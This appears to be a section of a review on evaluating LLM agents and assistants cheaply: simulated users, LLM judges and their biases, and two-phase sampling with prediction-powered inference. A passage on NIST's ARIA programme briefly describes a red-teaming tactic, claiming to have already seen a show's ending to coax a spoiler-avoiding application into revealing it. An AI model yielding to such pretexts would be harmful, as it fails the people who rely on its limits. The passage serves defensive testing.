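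Simulated customers also object less than people do. In another task, the conversation got stuck on a reservation for the wrong trip. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and asked the agent to add bags to that reservation anyway.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators led to a higher success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode", because it rarely has to deal with missing information or impatience.

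That is probably part of the explanation, but participants' mistakes may be another. They were playing strangers from written instructions, and a customer who asks for the wrong item can cause a failure even if the agent does everything right. Real customers know their own orders better, so the agent might succeed more often with them than it did in the study.

Simulators also gave more favorable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

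People considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the database check. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the check, which may reject a solution that would satisfy a customer. But customers can't see the database, so they may also have missed real failures. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 simulated conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Evaluators therefore need to measure satisfaction and success separately, whether a person or a model plays the customer.

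A single simulated customer also can't represent everyone. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries do 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulator averaged 50%. The agent's success rate with American participants was fairly close, at 45.2%, but that figure combines 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

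The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did.

### Stronger models are not always better simulators

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the small, older Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's models improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. One likely reason for the mixed results is that developers train models to be clear and patient assistants, which makes them worse at playing unclear and impatient customers.

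Telling a simulated user to act more like a person can make the simulation worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

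Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, also found that models simulating whole meetings and debates produced far fewer misunderstandings and interruptions than people do. When instructed to include them at a human rate, the models produced too many.

Dou and colleagues got better results with detailed profiles of real users. Each profile described one person's habits, such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers extracted each profile from a conversation whose rating they were trying to reproduce, so the profile could contain hints about how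 that conversation had gone.

### Training assistants with simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so another way to judge a simulator is to test whether people prefer the assistant it helped to train. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training (fine-tuning) on real users' messages from WildChat. LLM judges scored the conversations, and the training rewarded the assistant for higher scores.

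Then 283 people each wrote a text, such as a blog post, with the help of two of the assistants, and chose the better reply at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time.

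Making the role-playing model larger gave no clear benefit on WildBench, the benchmark of difficult requests from WildChat, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did help. The assistant trained with it had a win rate over the untrained assistant of 68% when the simulator had 7 billion parameters and 75% when it had 32 billion. A larger model may learn more from real messages, while a role-playing model without such messages mostly becomes more fluent.

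Fine-tuning on real messages did not work as well in τ-bench. UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and payments, whereas someone writing a blog post can change direction freely, so the best simulator for one task may be a poor choice for the other. Suh and colleagues also tested only small assistants, and their tests with people covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics or coding.

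### Can a biased simulator still rank systems correctly?

Many evaluators only want to know which of two systems is better, and a biased simulator may be good enough for that. If simulated customers add 12 points to every agent's success rate, agents that succeed with 60% and 50% of people will score 72% and 62%, so the ranking is still correct.

Bodhwani and colleagues provide some support for this argument. In their study, simulated customers talked to 25 agents, and an LLM judge scored the conversations. The judge's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by actual success, and at 0.93 when a model from another company played the customers.

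The method was much less reliable for agents with similar success rates. When two agents' success rates were within 10 points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for larger differences. Over half of the pairs among the better agents were this close, and those are the pairs a buyer is most likely to compare. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance variation in the success rates.

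However, Bodhwani and colleagues measured success in the simulated conversations, so their result tests the judge more than the simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so their study can't show whether people would rank agents the same way simulated users do. The correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 that Dou and colleagues found with real users' ratings are more direct evidence, but they still allow for considerable error.

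A ranking can be wrong even with a large sample if the simulator helps some agents more than others. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and agent B guesses. With real users, who often leave details out, A succeeds 65% of the time and B 50%. If simulated users give every detail at the start, A's questions are no longer an advantage, and B may score higher because it is slightly better at using tools.

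Training an assistant with a simulator can create this kind of bias. When Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with the role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with that simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 and the untrained one scored 68.5. Judging by these scores, people should have strongly preferred the trained assistant, but they showed no clear preference. A developer could introduce the same bias without training the model, by repeatedly adjusting a system to score better with the same simulator.

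The bias also matters when a company requires a fixed success rate, even if the ranking is right. If the requirement were 70%, the agent in the τ-bench study would pass with the most favourable simulator and fail with people.

### Conditions for a valid simulation

HCI research suggests relying on a model of users only if its designers built it from observed behaviour, checked it against real users and stated where it applies. Gray and colleagues met all three conditions in their study of telephone operators. They used observations of operators at the existing workstation, then predicted call times at the new one from the manufacturer's specifications. They made these predictions without knowing the field trial's results, so they could not have adjusted the model to fit them. They limited their claims to experts doing routine work with few errors.

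Many simulated users don't meet the first condition, because they rely on the evaluator's instructions and what the model has already learned about how customers behave. Profiles and fine-tuning based on real conversations come closer to meeting it. For the second condition, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator can then check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. These people should be different from those whose conversations were used to build the simulator, which could otherwise do well by imitating them.

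The third condition matters because success in one setting may not carry over to another. A simulator that imitates airline customers well may be poor at imitating patients. In the Oxford study, simulated patients were little help in finding the scenarios that real people would struggle with.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about simulated participants in social science. It cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Looking only at the successful replications would therefore make the models seem much more reliable than they are.

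Hullman and colleagues consider uncorrected simulation useful for exploration, such as finding flaws in a planned study. For firm conclusions, they recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses results from people to correct the simulated ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 simulated tasks, and the evaluator then has people take the simulator's place on 100 of those tasks, picked at random. On these 100, the agent succeeds 76% of the time with the simulator and 64% with people. Simulation therefore inflates the success rate by about 12 points, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 tasks is 63%.

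The correction removes the bias on average, but the estimate's precision depends on how often the simulated and human results agree on the same task. If they differ on 16 of the 100 shared tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 9 for the human results alone. If they differ on 40, the margin is about 12 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulated results.

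## How should a limited budget be divided?

Using results from people to correct simulated ones is an example of *two-phase sampling*, which survey researchers used long before language models existed. They take a cheap measurement of every case in a large sample and an expensive measurement of a random subset, then use the cases measured both ways to learn how the two measurements are related. For example, a forester might estimate the timber in 1,000 trees by eye, then fell 50 of them at random and measure the wood.

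The method works with any cheap test. Suppose that a realistic test, in which a person answers messages with the help of a model's summary, costs $50, and that an LLM judge can grade a summary for five cents. With $10,000, an evaluator could run 200 realistic tests and nothing else. The same money would also pay for 192 realistic tests and 8,000 judged summaries, including the 192 that people used. The evaluator can then combine the results:

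estimate = *R* + *w* × (*J*all − *J*both)

Here *R* is the success rate in the realistic tests, *J*both is the judge's pass rate on the same summaries, and *J*all is its pass rate on all 8,000. The weight *w* depends on how well the judge's grades predict the realistic results. Suppose people succeed with 60% of the 192 summaries, and the judge passes 64% of those but only 59% of all 8,000. The 192 were probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be below 60%. With a weight of 0.8, it is 60 + 0.8 × (59 − 64), or 56%.

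*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought this idea to machine learning, using a program's predictions as the cheap measurement. For a simple average, its method is the same as a 1976 survey formula that sets the weight to 1, as *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out. The 2023 paper extended the method to medians and other quantities, with margins of error that stay valid however bad the predictions are.

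Bad predictions can still make those margins wider than they would be without the predictions, as in the example where simulated and human results differed on 40 of 100 tasks. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solved this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions. If the predictions are useless, their weight is close to zero and the evaluator loses little more than the cost of the cheap tests.

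The method has conditions that are easy to break. Song, Kluger and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that the cases with both measurements must represent the rest, so an evaluator can't pick the 192 summaries that are easiest to test. The evaluator also can't use the same cases both to develop and to correct the cheap measure. Someone who rewrites the judge's instructions until its grades match people's on the 192 summaries will underestimate how often it errs on the other 7,808 and report too small a margin of error.

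### How much a cheap test is worth

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*]

where *n* cases get both measurements and *N* cases, including those *n*, get the cheap one. σ² is how much the realistic result varies from case to case. ρ is the correlation between the two measurements, which is 0 if the cheap one predicts nothing and 1 if it predicts the realistic result perfectly. Realistic tests alone have a variance of σ²/*n*.

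The variance is lowest when the evaluator runs

*N*/*n* = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × (price of a realistic test / price of a cheap one)]

cheap tests for every realistic one. The table applies this to the $10,000 budget, with slight rounding so that the money comes out even.

| Correlation (ρ) | Realistic tests | Cheap tests | As precise as this many realistic tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 198 | 2,000 | 215 |
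| 0.5 | 196 | 4,000 | 257 |
| 0.8 | 192 | 8,000 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 188 | 12,000 | 928 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by a factor of about 2.6 compared with 200 realistic tests, and the margin of error shrinks from about 7 percentage points to just over 4. At 0.3, the variance falls by less than a tenth. In every row, the evaluator still spends at least 94% of the money on realistic tests, because a few hundred dollars buys thousands of cheap ones.

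A cheaper judge would add little precision. At a correlation of 0.8, a judge that costs five cents per grade makes 200 realistic tests as precise as 512. A free judge with unlimited cases to grade would raise that only to 556. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, finds the same limit for human ratings. With a judge whose squared correlation with human ratings (ρ²) is 0.7, an evaluator needs 65 ratings and 2,000 judged cases to match the precision of 200 ratings alone, and would still need 60 ratings with millions of judged cases.

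Some cheaper tests still cost too much to justify spending part of the budget on them. The short version of PaperBench costs almost half as much as the full one, and the two versions' scores correlated at only 0.48. By this formula, an evaluator would get a more precise result by spending the whole budget on the full version.

All these figures depend on the correlation, which the evaluator has to measure in a pilot study. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of it. If 30 cases show a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. If the evaluator plans for 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.6, the final estimate will still be valid but much less precise than expected.

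The correlation and the correction can both change when a new model comes out. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge needed almost no correction for four earlier models' freelance work, but an evaluator who relied on that would have overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. Every new model therefore needs some new human ratings. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of advice on executive decisions, lists as a limitation that adding newer models gets harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

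### Sending the hard cases to people

A random sample wastes some human effort on cases that the judge grades reliably. Kim cites a 2026 study in which experts and language models rated 21 aspects of empathic communication. Their agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator could have people rate mostly the aspects that the judge grades unreliably.

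In one of Kim's examples, the cases are split evenly between two types, with a judge's ρ² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The best design has people rate 33 cases of the first type and 61 of the second. Compared with sampling both types at the same rate, such designs only modestly reduce the number of human ratings needed. The largest reduction Kim finds is 12.9%, when the two values of ρ² are 0.8 and 0.1. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it is barely 2%.

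Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, decide case by case whether to add an expensive rating to the cheap one. The cheap rater also estimates how likely it is to be wrong, and the chance of paying for the expensive rater rises with that estimate. Among the cases that get an expensive rating, those that were less likely to get one count for more, which keeps the average unbiased.

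They tested this on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. For the same precision, the method cost only about 40% as much as using expensive ratings alone. But both raters were models. The expensive one was the majority verdict of ten answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict that verdict. The team could also use data from other pairs of models to set up the method, and the improvement was smaller when they had to pay for 200 expensive ratings first to learn how the cheap rater behaved. On a question-answering task with human ratings, choosing cases this way was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the cheap rater's estimates of its own errors varied little from case to case.

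### How LLM judges work

An LLM judge is the usual cheap way to evaluate open-ended text. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) compares a cost of $5 per human judgement with a cent or less per LLM judgement, so 10,000 judgements would cost $50,000 with humans or at most $100 with an LLM.

A judge can grade one answer at a time or compare two and choose the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the weaknesses of both formats. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Grading each answer separately avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences between answers, and the grades may shift if the evaluator changes the judge.

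Fine scales can also give a false sense of precision. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's grades fell into only three distinct groups (1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10), so an 8 and a 9 meant much the same thing.

Language-model judges have several known biases, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) list in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They tend to favour their own answers, longer answers and answers that contain lists, whatever their quality, and the order of two answers can affect which one they choose. Judges also avoid extreme grades, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The effect of order is easy to reduce by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, as Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues did.

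Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove the effect of length from a judge's choices on a set of questions with seven answers each. With the correction, the method found 52% of the two best answers, down from 58%, because the reference ranking also rewarded detail. GPT-4 had produced that ranking, so the ranking may have had the same bias. But humans also tended to give longer answers higher scores on a set of summaries, and the correction made the results worse there too. Two-phase sampling avoids the problem because it corrects the judge's average error, whatever the cause.

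Using several judges helps less than one might expect, since models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* judges is as precise as the average of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 32 is worth about two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reduce real panels in this way.

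Some newer judges run explicit checks on the work before they grade it, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews them. These checks should help with errors that a quick reading misses, but they don't guarantee good judgement. The Center for AI Safety's judge inspected the files and still gave scores that were far too high.

### What agreement figures hide

Evaluators often justify using a model as a judge by how often it agrees with people. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the graders agreed with each other. GDPval's grader agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

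Neither result shows how useful a judge is for measuring one model. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that passes every answer is right 90% of the time, but its grades don't help identify the wrong ones.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for answers that are either right or wrong. If a judge grades at least half of the answers correctly but makes at least as many mistakes in grading as the model makes in answering, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. As a result, no unbiased method that combines the judge's grades with a random sample of human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

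For example, if the model gets 100 of the 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes, the best case for the evaluator is that the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and fails 100 right ones. Half of the answers that the judge fails are then right, ρ² is 0.44, and the judge's grades make each human label worth at most 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, it still agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but each label is worth only about 1.25.

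Under these conditions, the $10,000 budget could give at most the precision of about 376 realistic tests, although the table lists 512 at a correlation of 0.8. Results in practice were often below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for several judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers. With right-or-wrong grades, that saving stayed below twofold except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

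The limit matters less when an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, it is easier to check a week of meetings for double bookings than to schedule those meetings for ten people. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from twofold to eightfold. A judge is therefore probably most useful for narrow questions with a definite answer, such as whether a summary includes the new date of the dinner.

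Without any human labels, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so B is better by 95 to 85. But under this key, a model loses a mark when it is right and the judge is wrong, and gains one when both are wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Real models don't overlap this neatly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse, even though Llama 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly.

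Someone reading a judge's scores needs to know how the evaluator set up the judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose 45 questions for evaluators to answer, including which version of the model they used, how they chose the criteria, and what those criteria miss. They observe that researchers who use judges to grade summaries rarely specify what kind of summary they mean or who would read it.

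### Cheap tests first, realistic tests later

Two-phase sampling gives a better estimate for one model. An evaluator choosing among many models can also save money by testing in stages, much as successive halving does with agents.

Suppose ten models could write the message summaries. Splitting $10,000 evenly would pay for 20 realistic tests of each, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for a model that succeeds 70% of the time. The evaluator could instead spend $200 in total to have a judge grade 400 summaries from each model, then spend the rest on 65 realistic tests of each of the three with the highest grades, which would reduce the margin to about 11 points.

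The cheap stage only has to avoid discarding the best model. A judge that scores every model too high can still do this if it inflates all the scores by about the same amount. To check for uneven inflation, the evaluator can also run the realistic tests on one of the rejected models, chosen at random. If that model does as well as the three finalists, the judge is probably a poor filter.

The final decision needs stronger evidence, since Liao and Xiao's objection to relying on cheap tests alone applies to any wide release. A realistic test with messages that the evaluator supplies may not show how people use summaries of their own messages. A field trial like METR's, which paid developers $74,000, would far exceed this budget, but a company can give a new model to a small share of its users and watch for problems before everyone gets it.

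The advice to work "from the downstream up" can also improve the cheap stage. Suppose a trial shows that people miss deadlines because the summaries mention them last. The evaluator can add the placement of deadlines to the judge's criteria, then use the trial's results to check whether the judge now catches the problem. Later cheap tests will then be a better filter, which makes the expensive trial easier to justify.

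NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines three kinds of test. In *model testing*, evaluators check whether an application can do what its developer says. In *red teaming*, people try to make it fail. In *field testing*, people use it as they ordinarily would.

One scenario from ARIA's pilot involved an application that discusses television series without giving away what happens next. Model testing can show whether it discusses the series accurately and withholds later events when asked about them directly. A red teamer might claim to have already seen the ending to get the application to reveal it. An ordinary viewer might never try that, but might ask whether a favourite character is worth getting attached to, and the answer could give away too much. A budget spent only on model testing would miss both failures.

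### Why product teams often can't use their results

Most companies that build on a language model have far less money for evaluation than its developer. The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden interviewed in early 2025 relied mainly on people. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers or clinicians, and 12 started with informal "vibe checks". Thirteen used automatic tests of some kind, but only three used an LLM judge. Some consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a full benchmark such as MMLU on their product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

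Van der Maden cites an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, which reported that manual testing took up 76.6% of their evaluation effort. The smaller companies' reliance on manual testing therefore wasn't only due to their size.

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements. Some results were too general. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronising, but not whether to change its instructions, the length of its replies or the order in which it asked questions. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. A product may combine a model, instructions, a search system and several settings, and a low score doesn't show which of them caused the problem. One practitioner asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for how well its answers matched the source documents, and the best answer was that they would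 watch for trends.

The interviews describe what people said they did. Van der Maden recruited partly through professional networks, so the sample may lean towards people interested in evaluation. If even they struggle to use their results, teams that pay less attention to evaluation probably do no better.

Van der Maden recommends deciding before a test how each likely failure would show up and what the team could change in response. Teams should also change one thing at a time and record what happened, even if this seems slow, because practitioners who couldn't find the cause of a problem sometimes threw everything out and started again.

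A team can gain more from a small diagnostic test than from a more precise overall score. Suppose an assistant that answers questions about company policy is wrong 40% of the time. The team could rerun 50 of the questions, giving the model the correct policy document instead of letting the assistant search for it. If the error rate falls to 10%, most of the failures come from the search system, and switching to a more expensive model would waste money. If it stays near 40%, the team should look at the model or its instructions. Testing another 500 questions in the usual way would measure the error rate more precisely but wouldn't show the team what to fix.

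### Sharing results

Evaluators could avoid paying for the same runs twice if they published more than a single accuracy figure. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Every Eval Ever, an EvalEval Coalition project meant to make such sharing easier by collecting results in a common format. The project provides a standard way to describe how a test was run, software that checks that submissions follow the format, and converters for the logs of widely used testing programs, including HELM. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to its public collection.

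Using every expensive result twice would halve the cost, while medium-difficulty filtering already cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The article's suggestion that using each result just twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined therefore looks too optimistic. But the two approaches can be used together, and reusing a result doesn't make it less precise.

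Logs of individual answers are much more useful than averages because an evaluator can use them to find the medium-difficulty tasks, choose questions for a shorter test, or train software that stops hopeless runs early. If the logs include grades from both an automated judge and people, an evaluator can estimate the correlation between them before paying for a pilot.

Sharing also has drawbacks. Published questions and answers can end up in a new model's training data. Contributors may share only the results they like, so a collection can give too favourable a picture even if every entry is accurate. The most realistic tests of a company's own product often contain customers' messages, which the company can't publish, so shared logs are little help with those tests.
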